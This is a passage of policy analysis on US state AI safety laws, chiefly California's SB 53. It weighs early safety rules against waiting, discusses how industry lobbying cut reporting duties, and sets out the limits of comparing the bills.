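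Suppose a compulsory safety test would cost developers $10 million a year, and better tests will be available in two years. In the meantime, the test has a 1% chance of preventing a $5 billion disaster, an expected benefit of $50 million. Acting early is worthwhile if the legislature replaces the test after two years, at a total cost of $20 million, but waiting would have been better if the test stays in place for ten years and costs $100 million.

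Much therefore depends on how easily lawmakers can correct a mistake. In July 2024 Anthropic warned that detailed rules could end up "locking the industry in" to poor practices. This is less convincing now, because Biden's order lasted under fifteen months and New York's release ban was in force for about a week. Weak rules may last longer. California's definition of a reportable incident did not change in the months after the Hugging Face hack, even though the company responsible had asked for a broader one.

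Waiting can also lead to bad rules. Wiener told a legislator in September 2025 that if nobody acted and something went badly wrong, "there will be a strong reaction" that might stifle innovation. Legislators writing a law in the weeks after a disaster would have little time to get it right.

The transparency-first approach requires developers to disclose what they know so that the state can use that information to write better rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, called this "evidence-generating policy" in an interview with the San Francisco Public Press. Ziosi and coauthors defend SB 53 on the same grounds and point out that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since become documented concerns.

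Bengio, who supported SB 1047, objected that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", as Andrews reported. Other industries have to do more than publish their own assurances. SB 53 also names no finding that would trigger stricter duties, so a developer could disclose something alarming and face no further requirements until the Legislature voted to impose them.

The argument for starting with transparency is a good reason to begin with reporting duties, but it counts against many of the cuts to SB 53. A legislature that wants evidence should require developers to report stolen model weights, near misses, and how much access outside testers had. California's legislators removed all three requirements from the July text.

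The argument also applies only for a limited time. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once companies knew which practices worked. That meant August 2026 at the earliest. Two months later, the company was circulating a federal bill that would permanently bar the Commerce Department from setting safety standards for models.

### Limits of the comparison

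The cases are few and not independent. Wiener wrote both California bills, and New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. Bengio led the report behind the evidence dilemma, helped write the EU Code and campaigned for SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group, also co-wrote the Carnegie report defending SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Several texts may therefore share a feature because the same people worked on them or because one copied another, rather than because the same pressures produced it.

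Sponsors may have included some of the lost duties in order to trade them away. A sponsor who wants a $1 million fine might first ask for $10 million, and would lose nothing if the figure fell to $1 million. Asked why SB 53 had originally counted only disasters with more than 100 casualties, Mebust recalled, "We had to pick a number." Hochul also began with an extreme position, a near copy of SB 53, and gave some ground. If sponsors did plan to give up some clauses, comparing first drafts with final laws exaggerates what industry pressure achieved. No sponsor has admitted to doing this, and few would while they still had bills to negotiate.

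The best evidence would be a record of who asked for each deletion. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had been involved in each edit to SB 53 and why it was made. A spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."
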